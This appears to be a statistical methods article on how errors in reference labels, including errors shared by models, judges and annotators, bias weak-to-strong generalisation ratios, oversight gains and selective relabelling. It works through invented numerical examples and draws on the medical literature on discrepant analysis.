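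PGR divides any error in the student's score by the gap between the ceiling model and the weak supervisor, so the size of the excess depends on that gap. The gap is also an estimate, and if it comes out near zero, the ratio can take almost any value, positive or negative. The test would have needed about 60,000 items to distinguish Le and colleagues' gap of about 0.08 points from zero, even if the two models had differed on only 1% of the items.

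### Putting an interval on PGR

The simplest way to calculate an interval for PGR is a paired bootstrap. A researcher draws a new test set of the same size from the original items, with replacement, and keeps the three models' results on each item together. The researcher calculates PGR on this new set and repeats the process a few thousand times. The interval spans the middle 95% of these PGR values.

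The bootstrap should also keep related items together. For the multiple-choice datasets of Burns and colleagues, it should draw whole questions, not the yes/no items made from them. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, has a function that resamples whole groups. Miller found that accounting for groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage.

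An ordinary bootstrap can fail when the gap is small. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, recommends it only if the denominator's standard error is less than a third of its mean. An older method, Fieller's, works in either case. Let *N* be the student's lead over the weak supervisor and *D* the ceiling model's lead. For each candidate value *r* of the PGR, the method asks whether *N* − *rD* is close enough to zero, as it should be if *r* is correct. The 95% interval contains every *r* for which

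$$\frac{|N - rD|}{\sqrt{\text{SE}_N^2 - 2r\,\text{Cov}(N,D) + r^2\,\text{SE}_D^2}} \le 1.96$$

The covariance term is there because both leads subtract the same weak supervisor's score.

The table applies Fieller's method to the running example. It assumes that the measured scores equal their expected values, and that the weak supervisor differs from the student on 21% of items and from the ceiling model on 26%.

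| | True labels | 10% random errors |
|---|---|---|
| PGR | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 95% interval, 1,000 items | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.62 to 0.89 |
| 95% interval, 200 items | 0.52 to 1.02 | 0.45 to 1.11 |

If *D* is not significantly different from zero, Fieller's interval is unbounded and may exclude no values. This is the right result when the data cannot rule out a gap of zero, although *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) suggests that this odd behaviour is the main reason researchers avoid the method. As Franz explains, any method that always gives a finite interval can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence level. Reporting PGR only when the interval is finite can cause the same shortfall.

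Researchers often treat the denominator of PGR as exact. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) gives one student's accuracy as 0.775 ± 0.009 and its PGR as 0.421 ± 0.042. The second margin is the first divided by the denominator, a gap of about 0.21, so it appears to leave out uncertainty in the gap. Franz advises against treating the denominator as exact because this often makes a ratio look more certain than it is. Resampling test items also doesn't capture variation between training runs, which researchers can measure only by retraining the models.

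### Errors concentrated in one class

Reference errors can be random within each class and still distort PGR. Suppose the true label is "yes" on 20% of items, and the reference wrongly labels a random 40% of those items "no". It makes no other errors, so *e* is 0.08. These errors are conditionally independent, because once the true label is fixed, they are unrelated to any model's errors.

| | Accuracy on true "yes" items | Accuracy on true "no" items | *a* | *m* |
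|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.668 |
| Student | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.858 |
| Ceiling model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.836 |

True PGR is 0.75, but measured PGR is 1.13. The student's answers and the reference labels are both "no" too often, so the student's *j* is much larger than (1 − *a*)*e*.

Chen and colleagues proved that if the reference's errors depend only on the true class, and the correct label remains the most common one in every class, then no model can expect to score above 1 − *e* and a perfect model reaches that score. They concluded that noisy labels are reliable for choosing between models. The theorem holds in this example, where a perfect model would score 0.92, yet the reference still ranks the student above a more accurate ceiling model. A score close to the maximum guarantees high true accuracy, but the theorem does not guarantee that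 the more accurate of two imperfect models scores higher.

Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on the two classes, fixes this problem. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, showed that balanced error on noisy labels is a linear function of balanced error on true labels, even if the two classes have different label error rates. PGR calculated from balanced accuracy is therefore the same on noisy and true labels. In the example it is 0 on both, because the student and the weak supervisor each have a balanced accuracy of 0.70. According to *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013), Menon and colleagues proved that no other measure built from a model's error rates on the two classes keeps the same best model under every pattern of such noise.

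The language test sets of Burns and colleagues are balanced, so plain accuracy against the reference labels equals balanced accuracy. EleutherAI scored its models by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a random "yes" item above a random "no" item. Charoenphakdee and colleagues proved the same straight-line result for this measure. Both projects' PGRs are therefore fairly safe from errors concentrated in one class, but not from errors that depend on other features of the items.

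### Items that are hard for everyone

Difficulty is one such feature. *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco, 2016) discusses the medical version, in which two tests both detect severe cases and miss mild ones. Their errors then coincide more often than they would if they were independent, which adds a covariance term to the measured accuracy.

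Suppose half of a test is easy and has perfect reference labels, while the reference is wrong at random on 20% of the hard half. Measured gaps keep their full size on the easy items and shrink to 60% on the hard ones. A student that closes the whole gap on easy items and half of an equally large gap on hard items has a true PGR of 0.75. Its measured PGR is 0.81, because the hard items, where it did worse, count for less. If a student instead closed more of the gap on hard items than on easy ones, its measured PGR would be lower than its true PGR.

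Real labelling errors are more common on hard items. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished a turn, used two labellers. Based on a listener's checks of 197 clips, the labels' estimated error rate was 0.7% where the labellers agreed and 6.5% where they disagreed. At these rates, an accuracy gap would measure about 12% smaller on the disputed clips than the same gap on the others, so the effect on PGR would usually be small, though it grows with the error rate. Su (2024), in *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification*, describes experiments by Holodnak and colleagues in which accuracy estimates that assumed independence became less reliable as the labellers' errors became more dependent.

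### More than two answers

On a task with several possible answers, a model and the reference can both be wrong and still disagree. If they give the same wrong answer on a share *q* of the items where both are wrong, the identity becomes

$$m = a - e + (1 + q)\,j$$

Two-class tasks have *q* = 1, so independent errors at a rate of 10% shrink the gaps by 20%. With four options and evenly spread mistakes, *q* is 1/3 and the same error rate shrinks the gaps by 13%. On chess puzzles, where many wrong moves are possible, *q* could be close to zero and the gaps would shrink by about 10%.

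The label errors still cancel out of PGR if *q* is the same for all three models. But *q* may differ, because some wrong options are more plausible than others and stronger models may avoid the plausible ones. In the running example with *e* = 0.10, suppose that on questions where the reference is wrong, every wrong answer from the weak supervisor or the student matches the reference's, and no wrong answer from the ceiling model does. Measured PGR would then be 0.80 instead of 0.75.

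## Errors the reference shares with a model or a judge

Label errors no longer cancel out of PGR if one model repeats the reference's mistakes more often than another. A model can then outscore a more accurate one by making the same mistakes as the person or system that produced the labels.

### How shared errors enter the ratio

The identity *m* = *a* − *e* + 2*j* holds on any two-class test, whether or not the errors are independent. Let *x* be the amount by which the shared error rate *j* exceeds (1 − *a*)*e*, its value under independence. The identity then becomes

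$$m = e + (1 - 2e)\,a + 2x$$

The first two terms are the score the model would get if its errors were independent of the reference's. The model's gain from sharing the reference's mistakes is 2*x*, where *x* is the covariance between the model's errors and the reference's.

If *x* is the same for all three models, it cancels out of both differences in PGR and the ratio is correct. Otherwise PGR is biased. A larger *x* for the student raises PGR, and a larger *x* for the ceiling model lowers it. A larger *x* for the weak supervisor reduces the numerator and denominator by the same amount, which lowers a PGR that is below 1 and raises one that is above 1.

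To compare the student with the ceiling model, it is enough to know their shared error rates:

$$m_{\text{student}} - m_{\text{ceiling}} = (a_{\text{student}} - a_{\text{ceiling}}) + 2\,(j_{\text{student}} - j_{\text{ceiling}})$$

So, apart from chance, a student that is truly less accurate than the ceiling model can score higher only if 2(*j*<sub>student</sub> − *j*<sub>ceiling</sub>) exceeds *a*<sub>ceiling</sub> − *a*<sub>student</sub>. If the student is truly 4 points less accurate, the share of test items on which it makes the same error as the reference must be more than 2 percentage points higher than the ceiling model's.

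Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare two diagnostic tests against an imperfect reference test. In the simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, the estimated difference between two tests was often close to the truth. It was badly wrong only when one test's errors correlated strongly with the reference's errors and the other test's errors did not. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* explains that a single classifier's accuracy looks too high when its errors correlate strongly with the reference's.

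### Two opposite cases

Suppose annotators who compare pairs of answers tend to choose the longer one, even when it contains a mistake. A ceiling model trained on their labels can learn this habit. In the hypothetical example below, 10% of the reference labels are wrong, and only the ceiling model has learned it.

| | *a* | *j* if independent | Actual *j* | *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 0.70 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.660 |
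| Student | 0.92 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.836 |
| Ceiling model | 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.900 |

True PGR is 0.22/0.20, or 1.10, which is super-recovery, but measured PGR is 0.176/0.24, or 0.73. The ceiling model repeats half of the reference's errors, which turns its true deficit of 2 points into a measured lead of 6.4 points.

The standard experiment is prone to this kind of bias because the ceiling model trains directly on labels from the same source as the test labels, while the student can learn the annotators' habits only through the weak supervisor's predictions.

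The bias can also favour the student. In the next case, *e* is again 0.10, but a language model similar to the weak supervisor produced the reference labels. The student has learned many of its supervisor's mistakes, and the reference labels often contain the same ones.

| | *a* | *j* if independent | Actual *j* | *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 0.70 | 0.030 | 0.060 | 0.72 |
| Student | 0.86 | 0.014 | 0.070 | 0.90 |
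| Ceiling model | 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.84 |

True PGR is 0.16/0.20, or 0.80, but measured PGR is 0.18/0.12, or 1.5. On a test of 1,000 items, 100 would have wrong labels. The ceiling model gives the true answer to 80 of those and matches the wrong label on 20, while the student gives the true answer to 30 and matches the wrong label on 70. On the 900 correctly labelled items, the student is right 830 times and the ceiling model 820 times. The student's measured score is therefore 900 and the ceiling model's is 840, although their true scores are 860 and 900.

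This second case requires the ceiling model to have avoided the reference's mistakes, which could happen if people labelled its training data and a model labelled only the test set. If the ceiling model had trained on the same model-made labels and also reached a *j* of 0.07, it would score 0.94, and measured PGR would be 0.82, close to the true value. Anyone assessing a measured PGR above 1 therefore needs to know the source of both the training labels and the test labels.

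### A measure of overlap in mistakes

Two accurate models agree on most items because both are usually right, so raw agreement is a poor measure of whether they make the same mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues proposed chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), which subtracts the agreement expected by chance.

On a multiple-choice test, each model spreads its probability over the options. The observed agreement is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer from its own probabilities:

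$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{o} p_{1i}(o)\,p_{2i}(o)$$

Here *p*<sub>1*i*</sub>(*o*) and *p*<sub>2*i*</sub>(*o*) are the probabilities that the two models give to option *o* of item *i*. The expected agreement is for two independent models that are as accurate as the real ones and spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options:

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1\,\bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{K_i-1}$$

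In this formula, $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities the models give to the correct option, and *K*<sub>*i*</sub> is the number of options for item *i*. CAPA is the observed excess divided by the largest possible excess:

$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

CAPA is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree. For example, if two models are each right on 90% of yes/no items, chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, CAPA is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5.

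CAPA is closely related to the bias in measured accuracy. On a yes/no test with one firm answer per item, the reference can take the place of the second model. Observed agreement is then *m*, expected agreement is *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*a*, and CAPA's numerator, the difference between them, is exactly 2*x*. In the second invented case, CAPA with the reference is 0.53 for the student and 0.11 for the ceiling model. This calculation needs the true labels. Researchers instead calculate CAPA between models, and treat the reference labels as correct when they estimate each model's accuracy.

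### What happens when a model supplies the verdicts

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether model judges favour models similar to themselves. They gave 39 models 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Nine judge models then marked the open-ended answers right or wrong without seeing the reference. The share of a model's answers that a judge accepted had an average correlation of 0.84 with the CAPA between that judge and model.

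More accurate models may both deserve better marks and resemble the judge more closely. After controlling for accuracy, the researchers found correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 between similarity and the judge's marks, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice versions and the Llama model 51%. The study does not establish that similarity causes the favourable marks, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing the model's ability.

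Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, came closer to the second invented case by using a model's answers as the answer key. They scored 71 models' answers to 14,042 MMLU questions against the answers of the most accurate model from each provider, then compared these scores with those from the ordinary key. Each judge model overstated the accuracy of less accurate models, especially those from its own provider, and understated the accuracy of more accurate ones.

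Independent errors spread evenly over the options could not have caused the inflation, because they lower the score of every model that does better than guessing. If a moderately accurate model supplied the reference for a weak-to-strong experiment, the supervisor's score would tend to rise and the ceiling model's score would tend to fall, so the gap between them, which is the denominator of PGR, would shrink.

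The second case also assumes that a student picks up its supervisor's habits and that a related judge then favours it. *Preference Leakage* (2025) examined this with students trained on answers that another model generated. Its leakage score measures how far a judge favours the student trained on data from a related model. The score averaged 23.6% when the judge and the data generator were the same model and 8.9% when they were different models from the same series, so switching models within a series reduces the bias but does not remove it. The average was 19.3% when the generator had itself learned from the judge's data, using the same instructions.

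### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A reference made by an unrelated model can still share errors with the model or judge. Kim and colleagues found considerable overlap in errors even between models from different companies. On the MMLU questions, each with three wrong options, two models that both missed a question chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. For 349 models on a second set of 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture overlapped more. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture.

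Goel and colleagues also found that overlap rises with capability. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups on both MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. Overlap was only slightly higher on harder questions than on easier ones, so question difficulty explained little of the trend.

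A majority vote does not remove mistakes that most voters share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy, while the best single model reached 90.5%. If researchers used that vote as a reference, almost 16% of the labels would be wrong, mostly on items where the models being tested are likely to fail too.

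Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much independent information a panel of model judges provides. The judges chose the better of two answers to prompts from RewardBench 2. The researchers calculated the correlation between each pair of judges' errors, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means errors on exactly the same items. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, their effective number is

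$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Ten judges built from five small open-weight models had an average correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different providers, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right on 91% to 93% of items. Their errors correlated at 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In the second invented case, the student's errors and the reference's correlate at 0.54, so the example assumes no more overlap than these three models appear to have.

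### Wrong labels can look like shared mistakes

Some of this apparent overlap may come from the reference labels. When a label is wrong, accurate models will all give the true answer and be marked incorrect. A researcher who trusts the label will count this as a mistake the models share.

Errors in the reference labels can make accurate judges' errors look strongly correlated even when they are independent. Suppose three judges are each truly right on 97% of items, their errors are independent, and 5% of the reference labels are wrong at random. Their measured accuracy would be about 92%, and the measured errors of any two would correlate at 0.59. Each pair would seem to err together about eight times as often as expected from independent errors at that measured accuracy. The measured errors of a weaker judge with a true accuracy of 68% would correlate with each of theirs at only about 0.13.

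These numbers are close to the pattern Hossain and colleagues found, including the low correlation of 0.07 between leading and open-weight judges. A 5% error rate is plausible for this benchmark, since Land and Bikel flagged about 10% of its items as suspect. The three leading models may well share real mistakes, but their measured correlation is weak evidence that they do.

Hossain and colleagues checked whether label errors affected their estimates by flipping between 1% and 10% of the labels at random. The average correlation rose only from 0.206 to 0.226, but they used the ten open-weight judges, which are wrong so often that a few bad labels make little difference. In the calculation above, two independent judges with a true accuracy of 68% would have a measured correlation of only 0.03. Random label errors therefore cannot explain the 0.21 among the open-weight judges. The researchers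 acknowledge that systematic label errors could still distort their estimates.

The same problem affects *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which compares language models with decision models, another type of automated judge. The two types agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The paper's possible explanations include shared training data and overly literal reading by the judges, but also unwritten conventions and disagreement among the raters. The study's data could not separate these causes.

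Label errors may also be part of the reason overlap rises with capability. As models improve, they make fewer real mistakes, so wrong labels account for a larger share of the points they lose. This effect is probably small in Goel and colleagues' MMLU-Pro results, if most of the models scored near the 41% and 51% in the example above. Two independent models with 50% accuracy on a ten-option test with 5% label errors would have a CAPA of about 0.03.

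Other results are hard to attribute to bad labels. Kim and colleagues found that two models from different companies, text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, both missed about 22% of the MMLU questions and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those, but the earlier audit of MMLU found errors in only about 6.5% of items. On the Colombian law test, the best model matched the answer key on at least 6% of items where the majority vote did not. If the majority had been right and the key wrong on those items, the best model would probably have matched the majority instead.

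Forecasting questions need no annotators, because later events settle the answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Part of any such correlation comes from the events themselves, since two forecasters who both give an event a 70% chance will have the same error whether or not it happens, even if 70% was the right estimate. The comparison with people still suggests that the models' forecasts are unusually alike.

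### Judges who have help

Shared errors also matter in scalable oversight, the study of how people or weaker models can supervise more capable AI systems. In a debate, two models argue for different answers before a judge. In critique, a model points out possible flaws in a piece of work. Researchers often summarise the result as the judge's gain in accuracy from the help. The identity applies to judges as it does to models, so on yes/no questions

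$$\text{measured gain} = \text{true gain} + 2\,(j_{\text{with help}} - j_{\text{without help}})$$

Suppose 10% of the reference labels are wrong, and a judge working alone has a true accuracy of 0.70 and a *j* of 0.03. An assistant raises the judge's true accuracy to 0.75 but also passes on some of the reference's mistakes, which raises *j* to 0.06. The judge's measured score rises from 0.66 to 0.77, so a true gain of 5 points appears to be 11. If another assistant produced the same true gain but helped the judge answer correctly where the reference is wrong, *j* might fall to 0.01, and the measured gain would be only 1 point.

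An assistant is especially likely to share the reference's mistakes if it learned from labels from the same source. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, studied 51 teenagers who looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from an image classifier. The classifier had trained on labels from the same public repository as the test labels. Measured against the test labels, the teenagers' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the classifier's help.

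One radiologist and two trainee radiologists then graded the X-rays independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. They judged 23 images too uncertain to call positive or negative. On the other 27, the teenagers' accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant in the main analysis. Most of the original gain had come from the uncertain images.

Baltay and colleagues found no sign that the classifier was more likely to match the repository's labels where they were mistaken, although the result looks like shared error. The classifier matched the repository's label on 17 of the 28 images where the panel's verdict differed from it, a smaller share than on the remaining images. The panel changed five images from negative to positive, and the classifier had already labelled three of them positive. The radiologists' initial grades agreed only slightly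 better than chance, so their verdicts may not be closer to the truth than the repository's labels. The study shows that a measured gain can depend on a contested reference, but not that the assistant and the reference shared errors.

A judge can also reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason, such as by rejecting a flawed solution over something unrelated to its real flaw. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) points out that most oversight studies check only whether the judge accepts or rejects an answer. Its five datasets contain long solutions in which experts have marked the specific errors, so researchers can also check whether the judge, or a model writing a critique, found the real error.

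### Gains that come from the judge's own knowledge

A real gain in accuracy may not show that judges are good at evaluating a model. In a 2022 experiment, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered questions from MMLU and QuALITY, a reading comprehension test, more accurately than either the people or the model did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and suggested a simpler explanation for the MMLU result. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

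This strategy can work well even if the person has no skill at spotting the model's errors. If the person knows the answers to 20% of the questions and the model is right on 75% of the others, the pair will score 80%.

The evidence for this explanation is conversation length. On MMLU, participants who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If questioning the model helped people find its mistakes, longer conversations might have produced better answers. But harder questions could also lead to both longer conversations and more errors, so the pattern does not prove that people were deferring to the model. Recchia and colleagues found no such relationship on QuALITY.

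They then ran two experiments with questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. The questions covered medicine, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. In the first experiment, 192 people answered four two-option questions each, before and after talking to a model. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model's own answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better by always accepting the model's answers.

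Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both options before the conversation. Reading them did not significantly improve participants' overall accuracy gain. It did help on the questions where the model's answer was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. They saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. The group that also received research suggestions from GPT-4 reached 73% accuracy, and the other group reached 74%. Ten more people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer averaged 73%.

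Online research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong, which Recchia and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias. The extra help may also have failed because the suggestions were poor. Experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

The problem that Recchia and colleagues identified in the 2022 result is different from label error. If people combined their own knowledge with the model's, their answers really were more accurate, and perfect reference labels would still show the gain. But the gain might not persist with a model whose knowledge already includes everything its judges know. With shared label errors, the gain may be smaller than it appears, or absent, and correcting the labels would reveal this. Testing whether people combined their knowledge with the model's requires questions that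 the judges cannot answer themselves, and a comparison with accepting the model's answer every time.

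## Rechecking only the disputed labels

Correcting the reference labels would show how much of a measured gain is real, but experts usually check only the disputed items, where a model and the reference label disagree. On a yes/no item, disagreement means that one of the two is wrong, but if both are wrong, they agree. Experts don't check those items, so the model still gets credit for its wrong answers.

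### Discrepant analysis

Medical researchers call this procedure discrepant analysis. They run a new test and an existing reference test on every patient, then use a third test, the resolver, only on patients whose results differ. Where the resolver contradicts the reference, they replace the reference result. They then score the new test against the revised results.

The procedure became popular for evaluating tests that copy a microbe's DNA to detect infections such as chlamydia. The older reference method, growing the bacteria in a laboratory, misses some infections, so when a more sensitive test finds them, they count as false positives. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, cite a hypothetical case in which a test that detects 98% of true cases appears to detect only 67.1%.

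Retesting the disputed samples raises a new test's measured sensitivity (the share of infected patients who test positive) and specificity (the share of uninfected patients who test negative). In a 2010 chlamydia study, *Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department*, retesting raised sensitivity from 93.6% to 94.5% and specificity from 88.6% to 93.6%.

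The statistician Alula Hadgu criticised rechecking only the disputed labels in a 1997 paper on DNA tests for chlamydia, and called it "inappropriate and unscientific" in the title of a 2000 paper. According to Subtil and colleagues, critics objected that the estimates are usually too high and that the new test helps determine the results it is scored against. Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, also found that the bias usually favours the new test.

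Defenders of discrepant analysis argued that scoring against an uncorrected reference is also biased, so discrepant analysis might be the less bad option. Few people made this argument in print. Subtil and colleagues cite one defence, by Schachter in 2001, and seven critical papers.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates diagnostic tests, consulted its expert panels on the question in 1998 and agreed with the critics. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) advises manufacturers not to report results revised in this way, and calls the method "a more complicated wrong solution". Some researchers still retest selectively. *Active Microbiological Surveillance for Contrasting Multi-Drug-Resistant Pathogens* (2025) compared a DNA test with culture and used a third test only where the two disagreed.

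### What a perfect judge still misses

Suppose a perfect judge adjudicates every disputed item on a yes/no test. The model's raw score is *a* − *e* + 2*j*, as before. The judge changes the label wherever the model is right and the reference is wrong, which gives the model another *e* − *j*. On the other disputed items the judge upholds the reference, and the score stays the same. The corrected score is therefore

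$$(a - e + 2j) + (e - j) = a + j$$

Even though the judge has made no mistakes, the score is too high by exactly *j*. The table shows two tests of 1,000 items. In each, 80 reference labels are wrong and the model's true accuracy is 90%.

| | Independent errors | 50 shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 828 | 870 |
| Both wrong | 8 | 50 |
| Only the model right | 72 | 30 |
| Only the reference right | 92 | 50 |
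| Raw score | 83.6% | 92.0% |
| Score after adjudication | 90.8% | 95.0% |

When the errors are independent, rechecking only the disputed labels moves the score from 6.4 points too low to 0.8 points too high. When 50 errors are shared, the score is already 2 points too high, and rechecking increases the excess to 5 points.

The raw score is off by 2*j* − *e* and the corrected score by *j*. Comparing the sizes of these errors shows that, on yes/no tests, checking the disputes brings the accuracy score closer to the truth only if the model repeats less than a third of the reference's errors. Discrepant analysis can therefore reduce the error on one test and increase it on another. Hawkins and colleagues reached a similar view about sensitivity and specificity, where the resolved figures are always higher than the raw ones and either can be closer to the truth.

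In the FDA's worked example, the reference is wrong about 15 of 220 patients, and the new test repeats 7 of those mistakes. The two agree on 211 patients at first and on 219 after a perfect resolver settles the nine disputes, although the new test is right about only 212. The FDA adds that even settling disputes by coin flip would raise the agreement, because resolving a dispute can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse.

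The judge's mistakes are often a smaller problem than the items the judge never sees. If the judge gets a random share *r* of the disputes wrong, the corrected score becomes *a* + *j* + *r*(1 − *a* − *e*). In both columns of the table, a judge who is wrong about 10% of the disputes adds only 0.2 points, because the mistakes that raise the model's score nearly cancel those that lower it.

The bias is smaller on tasks with more than two answers, because the judge also sees items where the model and the reference give different wrong answers. The excess is *qj*, where *q* is again the chance that two wrong answers match.

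### When models choose what people check

Most of the benchmark audits described earlier follow the same procedure, with a model or a panel of models in place of the new medical test. *Correcting disagreements between noisy human-annotated data and predictions*, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, simulates the procedure for a text classifier and human labels. It concludes that the uncorrected labels understate the classifier's performance and that correcting only the disagreements overstates it.

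Researchers use repaired benchmarks to compare many models, and rechecking only disputed labels can favor the model that flagged them. On a yes/no test with a perfect judge, a label changes only where the flagging model was right, so that model gains a point from every change. No other model can gain more, so the corrections may increase the flagging model's lead over another model but cannot reduce it. The lead measured with the corrected labels is also never smaller than the true lead.

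This matters for weak-to-strong experiments if the student does the flagging. In the earlier invented example with a measured PGR of 1.5 and a true PGR of 0.8, the reference had 100 errors on 1,000 items. The student repeated 70 of them, the weak supervisor 60 and the ceiling model 20. Suppose the supervisor's 60 include all of the ceiling model's 20, and the student's 70 include all of the supervisor's 60.

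| Labels sent to a perfect judge | Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling model | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 1.5 |
| Those the student disputes | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 1.5 |
| Those the ceiling model disputes | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.8 |
| All 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.8 |

When the student flags labels for review, the judge corrects 30, and all three models were right about all 30. Every score therefore rises by 3 points, and the false super-recovery remains but looks more credible because an expert has reviewed the labels. If the ceiling model flags the labels instead, the judge corrects 80. All three models are wrong about the 20 bad labels that remain, so each score is 2 points too high and the PGR is correct.

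Researchers can guarantee this outcome on a yes/no test by sending an item to the judge whenever *any* of the three models disputes its label. All three models then share any remaining errors, which raise their scores equally and leave the PGR exact. In this example, that means rechecking at least 28% of the labels, because the weak supervisor disputes that many. A researcher who only wants to know whether the student beats the ceiling model can send the judge only the items on which those two differ. Neither approach guarantees a fair score for a model tested later on the same corrected labels.

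For a benchmark that many people will use, the best protection is a varied set of flagging models. In the example with 50 shared errors, adding a second flagging model that repeats only 10 of them would lower the first model's corrected score from 95.0% to 91.0%, closer to its true accuracy of 90%. Several versions of the same model would add little variety.

When Philippov and colleagues corrected a set of word-sense labels, they used variants of GPT-5.5 to flag labels for review and left 4,554 of the final 4,861 unreviewed. They acknowledge a "structural tailwind" for language models and tried to measure its effect. The correction raised GPT-5.5's score by 3.8 points, but also raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 2.8 and that of Claude Fable 5, which came out after the flagging, by 3.3. The scores of older specialised systems changed by less than a point.

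The gains of the two outside models are good evidence that the corrections do more than reward agreement with GPT-5.5, but weaker evidence about the unreviewed labels. On the reviewed items, the leading models agreed with one another far more closely than the lexicographers did, which Philippov and colleagues interpret as a sign of shared biases. If the leading models make the same mistake as an existing label, the label stays uncorrected, and an older system that gave the right answer is still marked wrong.

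### Relabelling without the bias

The direct remedy is to check some of the undisputed items too. Meier proposed this for medical tests in 1998, and Hawkins and colleagues worked out the estimates and their standard errors. The reviewer draws a random sample from the undisputed items and gives each reviewed item a weight of one divided by its chance of review:

$$\hat a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{reviewed}} \frac{c_i}{\pi_i}$$

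Here *n* is the number of test items, *c*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if the model's answer matches the judge's verdict on item *i* and 0 otherwise, and *π*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability that item *i* is reviewed.

In the example with 50 shared errors, a judge might review all 80 disputed items and a random fifth (184) of the 920 undisputed ones. On average, the judge would find the model right on 30 of the disputed items and 174 of the sampled undisputed ones. Each sampled undisputed item counts five times, so the estimate is 30 + 5 × 174 = 900 correct items, or 90%, with a margin of error of about 2.7 points.

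This takes 264 reviews, a modest saving over the 320 or so that a simple random sample would need for the same precision. The saving was larger in an invented example from Hawkins and colleagues, where 800 resolver tests gave the same precision as a simple random sample of about 1,450. In that example, the new test's sensitivity was 90% against the raw reference and 95.6% by the weighted method. Resolving only the disputes would have given 98.6%.

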